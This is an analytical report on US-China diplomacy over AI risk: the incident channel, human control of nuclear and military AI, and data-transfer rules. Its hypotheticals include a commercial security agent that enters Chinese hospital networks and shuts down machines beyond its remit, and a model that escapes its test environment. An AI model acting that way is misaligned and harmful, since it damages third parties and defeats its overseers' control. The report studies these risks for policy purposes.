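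Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. China's science and industry ministries and its internet regulator also took part, but Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes their role as supporting. So the people most likely to know how Chinese developers test their models did not lead the meeting.

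The two governments also wanted different things from the meeting. According to Geopolitechs, Beijing treated AI much as it had treated climate change, as a subject on which cooperation could steady the whole relationship, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions. Neither side announced a date for another round.

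No second round followed. Asia Society reports that the channel did not survive the change of American administration, mainly because of how Washington had staffed it, and that the State Department envoy's post disappeared too. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes a former official who urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but said they "didn't seem particularly interested". The change of administration cannot be the whole explanation, since Biden had eight months left in office after Geneva. The mismatch probably mattered too, because neither delegation got what it came for.

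Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judges the results of the Biden-era talks modest. The one concrete understanding was the presidents' November 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons.

### Beijing and New York, 2026

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the model that found weaknesses in every major operating system, changed the Trump administration's mind. Officials said that the model alarmed both governments, and that the two quietly discussed an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. At the summit, the presidents agreed to begin government talks on AI.

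In July, Reuters reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side. The consultant Paul Triolo expected the first meeting to settle little beyond basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit. The American side proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to the Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China* (2026). Bessent's examples of the risks included agents that nobody controls and cyberattacks by non-state groups, the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026) reported. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that the two men had discussed AI, according to the Egyptian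 news site Elbalad.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that Chinese officials, for their part, doubted whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. The concern is reasonable, since American companies lead the field, and it matters for the incident channel because a government can only pass on warnings that its own companies have given it.

### Two accounts of one summit

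Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. A few hours later the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), with its version of what the presidents had agreed. The Chinese government released an eight-point list, and its Foreign Ministry commented separately on the term "super intelligence".

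| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| **Dialogue** | The two countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue on risks and benefits | The two sides agreed to establish an AI dialogue on risks and benefits |
| **Next round** | "By November 2026" | In November |
| **Incidents** | They agreed to establish a channel for "SI incidents" | They agreed to establish a channel for AI incidents |
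| **Name** | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |
| **Armed forces** | Work on crisis communication will speed up | The two sides will sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention |

The American clauses on AI come from Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese clauses come from the headline of Caixin's report (2026) and from *華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓* ("Washington Meeting Outlines a New Way for China and the US to Coexist on AI") by Li Yan (李艷, 2026), a director at a Chinese state think tank. The military row follows ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), which attributes the faster work to both governments and the memorandum to China's one-page statement.

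The two accounts nearly match in substance, which is some evidence that officials had agreed on the wording beforehand. The clearest difference is the name. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" his term, "SI", but Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Foreign Ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. The ministry's own texts kept "artificial intelligence". If one side later decided that only very capable systems count as SI, a notice about an "SI incident" could cover different events from one about an "AI incident".

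The dates also differ slightly. "By November" could include a conversation between the presidents, and Korea JoongAng Daily read it as their planned meeting in Shenzhen. ABC News describes the November event in the Chinese statement as a dialogue specifically about AI, so a conversation over lunch at the summit would be unlikely to qualify.

Both accounts leave out the more important details. Arab48 points out that the White House did not say how the channel would work, which agencies would run it or what kinds of incident would call for it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that nobody knows what a notification would contain. Li, writing from the Chinese side, suggested that the two countries set up risk warnings and incident notices and draw red lines around high-risk behaviour. Of these, only the notices have any basis in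 the September texts.

Trump initially had limited expectations. In his post about leaving SI as it was, he said this was "China's position also", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi, speaking at the White House, called instead for AI that is "always under human control".

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November. He said he expected the two sides to compare their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

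The risk of exchanging testing practices depends on what the governments share. Each could safely describe which dangers its developers test for, how long before release they test and who reviews the results. Sharing the test questions would be riskier, because a developer that has seen them can train a model to pass, and a detailed test of whether a model can help make a virus is itself a partial guide to making one.

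Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises the Treasury's text on the channel, describing it as a direct line on which either nation can promptly alert the other to serious incidents "involving its models". Read literally, this makes the country whose model caused the incident responsible for the warning. That would be a real concession, because a government would be volunteering bad news about its own industry. The wording also leaves a gap, because the victim often learns of an incident first. And many Chinese models are open-weight, so the person running one may be a criminal in a third country who is unknown to any Chinese developer.

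Ten days later, Bessent told CNBC that any AI-based attack "you see comes from these, the Chinese models", according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). His remark shows how easily such a line could be used for accusations.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese summary in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, they promised to cooperate more on AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing Xinhua, reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI. Bessent announced an understanding that humans would take part in military decisions.

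Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" at a press conference the next day. Nobody announced what they would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He may have meant only the military understanding, though he seemed to describe something broader when he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided they did not "destroy trillions of dollars of value". In Shenzhen he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* records. These remarks are consistent if he would accept a bargain with Xi but not rules from an international body, though they are weak evidence that any such bargain exists.

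Neither government appears to have announced, by early December, that the November round of the AI dialogue took place. The presidents did talk about AI in Shenzhen, so Washington could say that it met the literal terms of its fact sheet. A separate meeting of officials may have gone unreported, but China would probably have publicised an AI round, as it did a video meeting about tariffs. The Board of Trade, which the same summits created, held that meeting, its first, on 13 November, and China's Commerce Ministry announced it within a week, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

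The incident channel does not seem to be working yet either. On 10 November the two countries were still "establishing" it, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), and no office, opening date or test message has become public since. The military memorandum also appears to be unsigned. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Naming two offices and a date for a first test message would show more progress there than another statement of principle.

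### What a channel needs

Some people have compared the planned channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which was known as the "red telephone" but was never a telephone. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American officials needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum for a direct link, which opened that August as a pair of teleprinters. Each side wrote in its own language. Text gave leaders time to think and translators time to be accurate, and it left a record.

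The memorandum was short, but it made each government responsible for keeping its end of the link working and for delivering messages promptly to its leader. Operators sent test messages every hour. In June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* during the Six-Day War, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were only going to investigate. The Soviet armed forces could see the aircraft and might have misread their purpose, and hotlines are most useful for explaining this kind of action.

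The 1963 hotline had no list of permitted subjects. It didn't need one because only two leaders used it, and they used it rarely. AI incidents are frequent and mostly trivial, and lower-level officials would have to decide which to report, so an AI channel needs more rules than the hotline did.

**The definition of an incident** should rest on effects, because nobody knows the cause in the first hours. The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which governments wrote after Chernobyl, is a good model. It applies to accidents that release, or may release, radioactive material across a border in amounts that could matter for another state's safety. An equivalent for AI might cover any event in which an AI system appears to have seriously disrupted an essential service in the other country, or is likely to. Bessent's two examples, a runaway agent and a terrorist's cyberattack,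 can look identical to the victim, so a definition based on intent would leave officials arguing about which one had occurred.

The incident channel needs a threshold for reporting. A low threshold would produce daily notices that people stop reading, while a high one would delay the warning until after most of the damage. One solution is to give immediate notice of a danger to life or a system that nobody can stop, and to report the rest in a monthly list.

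**Named offices.** The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, made to stop American and Soviet ships and aircraft from harassing each other, required each navy to report collisions to the other's naval attaché, so officers knew whom to tell. An AI office has a harder job because private companies hold most of the facts, so it must be able to reach an engineer at any hour. Bessent and He Lifeng are the obvious people to negotiate the arrangement, but finance and trade officials are a less obvious choice to run it. An office attached to one minister may also close when he leaves, as the State Department envoy's did.

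Reactor four at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and Moscow said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after Swedish instruments had picked up the radiation. The convention that followed requires notice "forthwith", without setting a deadline. An AI incident channel would benefit from separate time limits for each step. Reasonable starting points would be thirty minutes to confirm receipt, six hours to send first facts and three days to explain the cause.

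The 1963 link encrypted its messages with single-use keys, which also made them very difficult to forge. AI can now imitate an official's voice well enough that a telephone call is weak evidence of who is speaking. A code can show that a message came from the right office, but not that the message is true.

**Protection against misuse.** A useful warning may describe a flaw that the sender has not yet repaired, which hackers employed by the receiving government could exploit. The sender can reduce this risk by describing symptoms and countermeasures without explaining how the flaw works. Each side would also want the other to promise not to use a warning as grounds for sanctions or prosecutions. Such a promise is hard to enforce, but a government that broke it would receive fewer warnings afterwards.

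The Incidents at Sea Agreement had two further features that the AI plan lacks. It set rules of conduct, such as a ban on simulated attacks, to prevent incidents as well as report them. Officers also met every year to review the past year's cases, mostly away from the press. The agreement did not end the harassment, and in 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. But the meetings, unlike the Geneva dialogue, continued through years of very bad relations.

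Cyber hotlines are a closer but less encouraging precedent. The United States and Russia agreed on one in 2013, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used a channel from that agreement to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. Russia received the message and continued to deny involvement. China and the United States agreed on a cybercrime hotline and regular ministerial talks during Xi's state visit in September 2015, but they last held those talks in 2017.

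### Calls that nobody answered

American officials have often had trouble reaching their Chinese counterparts in a crisis. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's calls for about a week. When an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach anyone with authority. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart because, the ministry said, Washington had not created the right atmosphere.

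The U.S. and Chinese armed forces had a telephone link and, since 2015, an agreed procedure for using it in a crisis. A new military memorandum would therefore fix the problem only if it changed what officials may do before their leaders have decided on a position, which in Beijing is usually very little. Beijing can also use silence as a punishment, and some Chinese strategists have argued that good crisis lines encourage the United States to take more risks near China's coast.

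An AI channel could still be useful. In those three crises, the Americans wanted to talk and China had a grievance. If an American AI agent were damaging Chinese hospitals, Chinese officials would be the ones calling, and they would want a quick answer. A Chinese model damaging something in the United States would be a harder test of the channel.

A partial remedy is to let duty officers confirm receipt of a message without anyone's approval, so that the first reply admits nothing and needs no political decision. Regular test messages would also help by making such replies routine, and they would show early whether either side had stopped staffing its desk.

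### A hospital outage, hour by hour

Suppose an American software company uses an AI agent to find and contain security problems in a customer's systems. The agent gets into the network of a group of hospitals in Chengdu, in western China, through a supplier the hospitals share with the customer. It mistakes ordinary machines for infected ones and shuts them down. This hypothetical case assumes that the channel exists, has staff and works as described above.

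| Hour | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | At 2 p.m. the records and laboratory systems fail at 11 hospitals | It is 1 a.m. in Washington, and nobody has noticed |
| **2** | Investigators trace the traffic to servers belonging to an American cloud company | Still nothing |
| **3** | The Chinese office sends the times, network addresses and effects, and asks the Americans to stop the traffic and keep the logs | A duty officer checks the code and confirms receipt within 30 minutes |
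| **5** | Ambulances go to other hospitals, and surgeons postpone operations | The cloud company identifies its customer and wakes an engineer, who finds the agent running |
| **6** | The traffic stops | The engineer shuts the agent down, and the office sends Beijing a list of the changes it made |
| **12** | Technicians use the list to restore the laboratories first, while rumours of an American attack spread online | The software company's lawyers object to handing over the full logs |
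| **24** | Officials compare the American account with the hospitals' own records | The office sends a preliminary account: a commercial agent, acting on no government's orders |
| **72** | The two offices agree on a short public statement | A fuller account follows, without details of the flaw until the supplier has repaired it |

The channel saves time here. Without it, Chinese investigators would have had to write to the cloud company's complaints address or go through an embassy, and most offices in Washington would not have opened until hour 8. The agent would have run for at least two more hours, and probably many more. Beijing also learns at hour 6 that someone in Washington is trying to stop the damage.

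How much that should reassure Beijing depends on what a guilty government would have done. Say Chinese officials begin with a 30 per cent suspicion that the attack is deliberate. They think an innocent American government would help promptly 80 per cent of the time, and a guilty one, pretending, 40 per cent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, says that prompt help should cut their suspicion to about 18 per cent:

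0.3 × 0.4 / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.18

Silence would raise suspicion to 56 per cent. If the help includes logs that match the hospitals' records, and a guilty government would manage that only 10 per cent of the time, suspicion falls to about 5 per cent. These figures are also invented, but they show why the contents of a message matter more than the channel used to send it. They also show why habitual silence is a problem. If Chinese officials stay silent equally often whether or not their country is at fault, American officials learn nothing from the silence and are left with their earlier suspicions.

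At hour 72, nobody has decided who pays for the postponed operations or whether the company may run the agent again. Chinese officials still cannot rule out that an intelligence agency disguised an attack as an accident, because a company has the full logs and its lawyers want to keep them. The American office may have lacked the legal power to order a shutdown at hour 5, in which case the shutdown depended on an engineer's willingness to help.

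The channel would have helped much less if the agent had run on a downloaded open-weight model on somebody's own computers. No developer could have shut it off, and there might have been no cloud company to call. Brookings lists open models among the questions that the dialogue must settle, along with China's access to American models and whether talks will cover chip export controls. Concerns about distillation could also hinder cooperation if Beijing asked for details of an American model and Washington suspected that China wanted to copy it.

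### Withholding a warning

An incident channel requires little of governments compared with limits on training. Each government gives up some secrecy about its companies' failures and must staff a desk day and night. In return, it gets earlier warnings and is less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. Neither has to slow its AI development, so even a government determined to keep its lead can agree.

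A government could still cheat by staying quiet about an incident, reporting it late, or sending false alarms to see how the other side responds and what it reveals. The victim will usually notice an incident that does visible harm, and the two sides can then find late or missing reports by comparing dates. An annual review like the navies' would be a good time to compare them.

Near misses are much easier to hide. If a model breaks out of its test environment in a laboratory and engineers catch it before it reaches anyone else's computers, no other country will see anything. Yet a rival would learn most about loss of control from these incidents, and developers have strong reasons to keep them private. Even the developer's own government may not know about them unless domestic law requires companies to report them. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told ThePrint that a channel for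 sharing observations and jointly monitoring safety incidents would be an important starting point. For that channel to cover near misses, each government would first have to find out what its own laboratories have seen.

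## Human control over nuclear weapons and military AI

American and Chinese leaders have tried to rule out one danger from AI by agreeing that people will stay in charge of decisions to use force. President Biden and President Xi agreed on this for nuclear weapons in November 2024, in a single sentence. Two years later, President Trump's treasury secretary said that Trump and Xi had agreed on something similar for all major military actions, but no text of that agreement has been published.

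### The Lima sentence

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. They signed nothing, and each government published its own summary. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) has the same sentence, except that the presidents "stressed" the need. The sentence doesn't mention AI in either summary, but it appears in a paragraph about AI in both. Xinhua's short report, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), made the point explicit by adding "instead of AI".

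According to the American text, the leaders also agreed to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's main summary left that out, but *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which the ministry posted a few hours later, included it. Beijing evidently accepted the sentence but gave it less prominence. The difference hardly matters, because any government will consider its own conduct prudent.

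The sentence on human control over nuclear weapons took the United States and China more than a year to negotiate. Before Biden and Xi met in Woodside in 2023, experts told Breaking Defense that nuclear command could be an easy point of agreement (*Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China*, 2023), but the meeting did not produce formal talks on the subject. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* points out that the United States had already made the commitment on its own. In May 2024, an American official publicly invited China and Russia to match it, as Asia Financial's *US asks China to declare AI will never control its nuclear arms* reported.

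China at first refused to accept the limit. Tarun Chhabra, the White House's technology director, reported the refusal in June, and The Washington Times (2024) dated it to the Geneva talks the month before. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported a belief that those talks had not covered nuclear decisions. Chhabra is the better source because he helped lead the American delegation.

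Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says China hesitated because its officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk and because a deal with Washington would expose a difference with Russia, which had opposed similar language in international bodies. He has not explained what changed China's mind. When reporters in Lima asked, he said only that there had been no agreement at Woodside and now there was one. The White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) also records him saying that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons, and that he had no assurance the Trump administration would carry the agreement forward.

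### What the sentence leaves out

The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had made a wider commitment on its own in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised to keep a human involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President". The word "informing" covers the warnings and advice that a president receives before deciding.

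Early warning is the most serious omission. On 26 September 1983, Soviet computers reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, correctly judged the alarm false, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered it. Petrov had no power to launch anything, and his job was to tell his superiors what the computers had found. If software had done that job and passed the alarm on, Soviet leaders would still have made the decision, so a promise like the one made in Lima would not have been broken.

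**Targeting** with AI can make nuclear war more likely even if AI has no role in launch orders, because a government that expects to lose its missiles has a motive to fire them early. The Washington Times cites testimony to a congressional commission that AI could sift sensor data to track mobile missiles on land and submarines at sea, the forces that countries rely on to survive a first strike. Chinese military writers have worried that this would weaken their own forces. They have reason to worry because China's arsenal is smaller. The Pentagon estimated in 2023 that China had about 500 operational warheads, while the United States had 1,770 deployed.

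**Advice to commanders** is the third omission. A program that ranks possible responses, or estimates how many people each would kill, could influence a leader's choice even though the leader still formally makes it.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and Bessent described their understanding on military AI to CNBC the next day. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* has the fullest record of Bessent's words. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese version, drawing on Xinhua's official account of the meeting. *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (張, 2026) reports, in Chinese, Trump's answer in an NBC interview.

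| Who | What the statement contains | Does it mention armed forces? |
|---|---|---|
| **Bessent**, 20 November | Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" | Yes, all decisions |
| **Bessent**, same interview | SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" | Yes, major actions |
| **Bessent**, same interview | "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Yes, but only the launch |
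| **Trump**, 19 November | Some limits on SI, at least at a minimum, are a good thing | No |
| **Chinese account**, 19 November | The two countries should guard against AI's risks and keep AI under human control | No |

Under the first of Bessent's three versions, a drone could not choose a target without a person, while under the third, a general could approve an offensive in the morning and leave thousands of drones to pick their own targets for the rest of the day. When NBC asked Trump what the minimum was, he said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions.

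The Chinese wording also repeats Xi's remarks about AI in general at the White House in September, which the Los Angeles Times reported. Xinhua presents the phrase as something Xi urged on Trump. Its summary of Trump's remarks lists AI only as an area for cooperation, along with farm products and energy.

Bessent is the only source for the military part of the understanding, though none of this proves that he invented it. Official Chinese summaries leave things out, as the main one from Lima did, and Trump and Xi may well have agreed aloud on something like his second version. UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* names no defence minister or officer from either side among those at the talks, although its list may be incomplete. The declaration that Trump and Xi issued with Vladimir Putin the same day covers nuclear war but does not mention AI, according to the Greek news site Newsbomb,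 which printed the text, even though it would have been an obvious place for a sentence on AI and nuclear weapons.

### Present without deciding

All these statements assume that a person who is involved in a decision also controls it. The American procedure for responding to a nuclear attack shows how someone can be involved without having control. A missile fired from the other side of the world takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a submarine can take much less, so the whole procedure has to fit into minutes. Its outline is public, but the uses of AI in the table below are hypothetical.

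| Step | What AI might do | How a person could be present without deciding | Does the Lima sentence apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Satellites detect heat from a launch** | Filter out fires and sunlight | An analyst sees only what the software passes on | No |
| **2. Radars track the objects** | Estimate their number and targets | An officer repeats the program's confidence score as his own | No |
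| **3. Commanders brief the president** | Write the summary | A general reads it aloud | No |
| **4. Advisers present the options** | Rank the possible strikes | The president sees only the top three | No |
| **5. The president gives the order** | Nothing | He accepts the first option because he has four minutes left | Yes |
| **6. Crews launch the missiles** | Relay and check the codes | They confirm that the order is genuine, not that it is wise | Unclear |

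The crews in the last step are not supposed to reconsider the order, but the people in the earlier steps are there to catch mistakes. They may fail to do so because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. This bias leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, when they follow a machine's advice despite better evidence against it.

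Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both kinds of error in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They had 80 students monitor gauges and respond to events in a simulated flight. Some students had only the gauges, and others also had a computer that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told the students that the gauges were always right and that the computer was very reliable but not perfect. When the computer failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When it recommended something that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

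Suppose a warning system produces 100 false alarms over its lifetime. An officer who examines each alarm independently and is wrong 5 per cent of the time would report five of them as real. An officer who defers to the machine as often as the students did would report 65. A visitor to the two command posts would see a human in the loop at both and could not tell which officer defers to the machine.

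Laboratory results from students may not apply to missile officers, who train for years and know the consequences of a mistake. Petrov's scepticism shows that a professional can resist a machine's judgement, but other trained soldiers have failed to do so. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members, after the battery's software classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The soldiers operating the battery were free to hold their fire, but had about a minute to decide.

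### Cheap to make, hard to check

The Lima promise required no change in American policy, which already went further. China gave up some diplomatic solidarity with Russia but, as far as outsiders know, no military plans. Leaders also like to keep the power to start a nuclear war for themselves. In return, each side gets a little reassurance that the other will not automate its launch orders. The Shenzhen understanding commits the two governments to even less, because each can decide afterwards what "major" and "involved" mean. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* notes that neither government has defined these terms or explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

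Such a promise is difficult to verify, even in principle. Software is harder to count than missiles, and human control also depends partly on what an officer is thinking. An inspector in a command post would see a person at a console whether that person was exercising judgement or just pressing "confirm". Engineers could also use a software update to change the officer's role overnight. No nuclear power would let a rival study its command system closely, because the rival might learn how to disable it.

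Some indirect evidence is less sensitive. Each government could tell the other how many minutes its procedures reserve for human assessment, whether two independent kinds of sensor must confirm a warning, and how often officers overrule the software in exercises. An overrule rate near zero would suggest weak human control, but a government could lie about the rate. Spies and defectors might eventually expose a lie, but probably years too late.

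### Two militaries in a hurry

On 30 September 2026, five days after Xi's state visit to Washington ended, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the twelfth American combatant command (Peniston, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*, 2026), at the same level as those that run operations in the Pacific or in space. Hegseth explained that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (The Korea Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, 2026).

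The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress* gives a target date of 1 October 2027 and describes a portfolio of drones, AI, and command and control systems. The command would also have some of the powers of a separate service, including influence over what equipment the military buys. The Pentagon has asked for $74 billion for drones and defences against them, about three times its earlier spending on autonomous warfare, according to an American newspaper report cited in Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026).

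None of this breaks the Lima promise, which is about nuclear weapons. Whether it fits the Shenzhen understanding depends on which of Bessent's versions one accepts. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which lets a commander exercise that judgment when deploying a weapon instead of when it strikes. The directive is compatible with Bessent's third version but hard to reconcile with his first.

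China's People's Liberation Army has also sought to use AI to make military decisions faster and act before its adversaries can, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA. This aim is long-standing. *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), by the analyst Elsa Kania, described Chinese strategists who expected combat to become too fast for human minds to follow and who debated whether people could stay in the loop at all. These strategists were giving their views rather than orders, and some of them wanted people to keep overall command.

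The Pentagon believes that China is moving towards "early warning counterstrike", launching its missiles when sensors detect an attack instead of waiting for the first explosions. American forces have long had a similar option. The change would give Chinese leaders minutes instead of hours to decide how to respond, and make them far more dependent on the systems that process the warning data.

Neither government is likely to slow down by itself. Li Yan, the Chinese think-tank director, compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma in which each side fears losing the initiative in military AI and other fields if it pauses alone. Faster weapons also weaken human control, even if nobody decides to abandon it. If an enemy's drones react in seconds, a commander who insists on approving every shot will lose their own drones, so commanders will give broader approvals earlier.

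### Is an unverifiable promise worth having?

Supporters can point out that a promise needs less checking when nobody gains much by breaking it. A president or general secretary who automated the launch order would give away his own authority. The published sentence also helps people inside each government. A Chinese officer who thinks a proposed system leaves too little to human judgement can quote Xi, which is safer than giving a personal opinion. Sullivan argued in Lima that two countries with no common ground on nuclear risk or AI had to begin somewhere, and that a simple principle was a good place to start.

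The first of these arguments doesn't hold for a leader who fears that a surprise attack will kill him before he can respond, because he has a reason to automate retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", for this purpose. The Washington Times describes it as able to launch missiles automatically if the leaders were dead or incapacitated. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), the last step belonged to a few duty officers in a bunker, who had a list of conditions to confirm. If Hoffman is right, Moscow could have claimed that humans were in control. China has the smaller force and more to fear from AI that finds missiles, so it might one day be tempted to automate too.

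Critics think promises of human control mislead because they draw attention to the decision to use nuclear weapons, the one step that nobody planned to automate. People who hear "humans will decide" may assume that someone has also dealt with the warning systems. The phrase can also shift blame to the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator who bears responsibility for a failure he had little power to prevent a "moral crumple zone". The term would apply to a tired officer who has one minute to decide whether to launch.

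An older declaration of the same kind suggests that such statements help leaders who already want to go further but do not restrain others. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Nobody could verify that either, but two years later they signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles and allowed inspections. The five main nuclear powers repeated the declaration in January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month and was soon making nuclear threats. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three leaders repeated it again in Shenzhen and promised dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date.

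By that standard, the Lima sentence is worth keeping. Both governments published it, its meaning is clear for what it covers, and negotiators could extend it to warning and advice by adding the word "informing" from the American policy. The Shenzhen understanding may do harm in its present form. If American commanders believe that China has accepted a limit on autonomous weapons, and Chinese commanders have never heard of one, the Americans will see the first Chinese drone swarm as a broken promise.

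Liao thinks both sides still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start, escalate or prolong a war. If they worked through a few together, they would have to specify which decisions they mean. A false radar track over the Taiwan Strait, with ten minutes to respond, would be a reasonable first case.

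## Data that crosses the border between rivals

Promising human control is easy for governments partly because they don't have to hand anything over. Sharing data gives the other country something it can use and the sender cannot take back. The United States and China now both restrict what data may leave for the other, and their rules apply even to hospitals that want to study cancer together.

### What a rival can do with data

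Data collected for one purpose can train AI for another. According to the US Department of Justice's *Data Security* page, foreign adversaries could use Americans' data to develop AI and military capabilities, as well as for espionage and surveillance.

Location data can both identify people and expose infrastructure. The US Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) describes how journalists obtained 3.6 billion location points from a data broker and used them to find where tens of thousands of military and security officials lived and worked. Another investigation found signals from up to 189 devices inside Büchel, a German air base that reportedly holds American nuclear weapons, and patterns in such data can show when the fewest guards are present.

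Sharing data is harder to reverse than signing a statement of principles, because a government cannot take back a file that a rival has copied. A genome is an extreme case because it stays the same for life and also reveals information about the person's relatives. In the worked game, a country that noticed cheating early could limit its loss by resuming the race. Early notice helps much less with data, since the rival already has the copy. A sender can plant a few invented patient records in a data set and watch for them elsewhere, but this catches only a thief who sells or publishes the data.

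### The American rule

The Justice Department's rule, which it describes as "effectively export controls", took effect on 8 April 2025. It names six countries of concern: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also applies to "covered persons", who include companies that are based in those countries or have at least half their ownership there, those companies' foreign employees, and people who live mainly in one of the six. The rule normally treats a Chinese citizen living in Boston as American.

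The restrictions begin when the data pass a threshold within 12 months:

| Data | More than |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other large-scale biological data, such as a survey of a person's proteins | 1,000 people |
| Fingerprints, face scans and other biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health | 10,000 people |
| Finances | 10,000 people |
| Linked personal identifiers, such as a name with a passport number | 100,000 people |

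If a data set combines several categories, the lowest threshold applies to all of it. The rule still covers files that have been encrypted or had names removed. It sets no minimum for location data from listed government sites, or for data that a seller markets as being about government staff.

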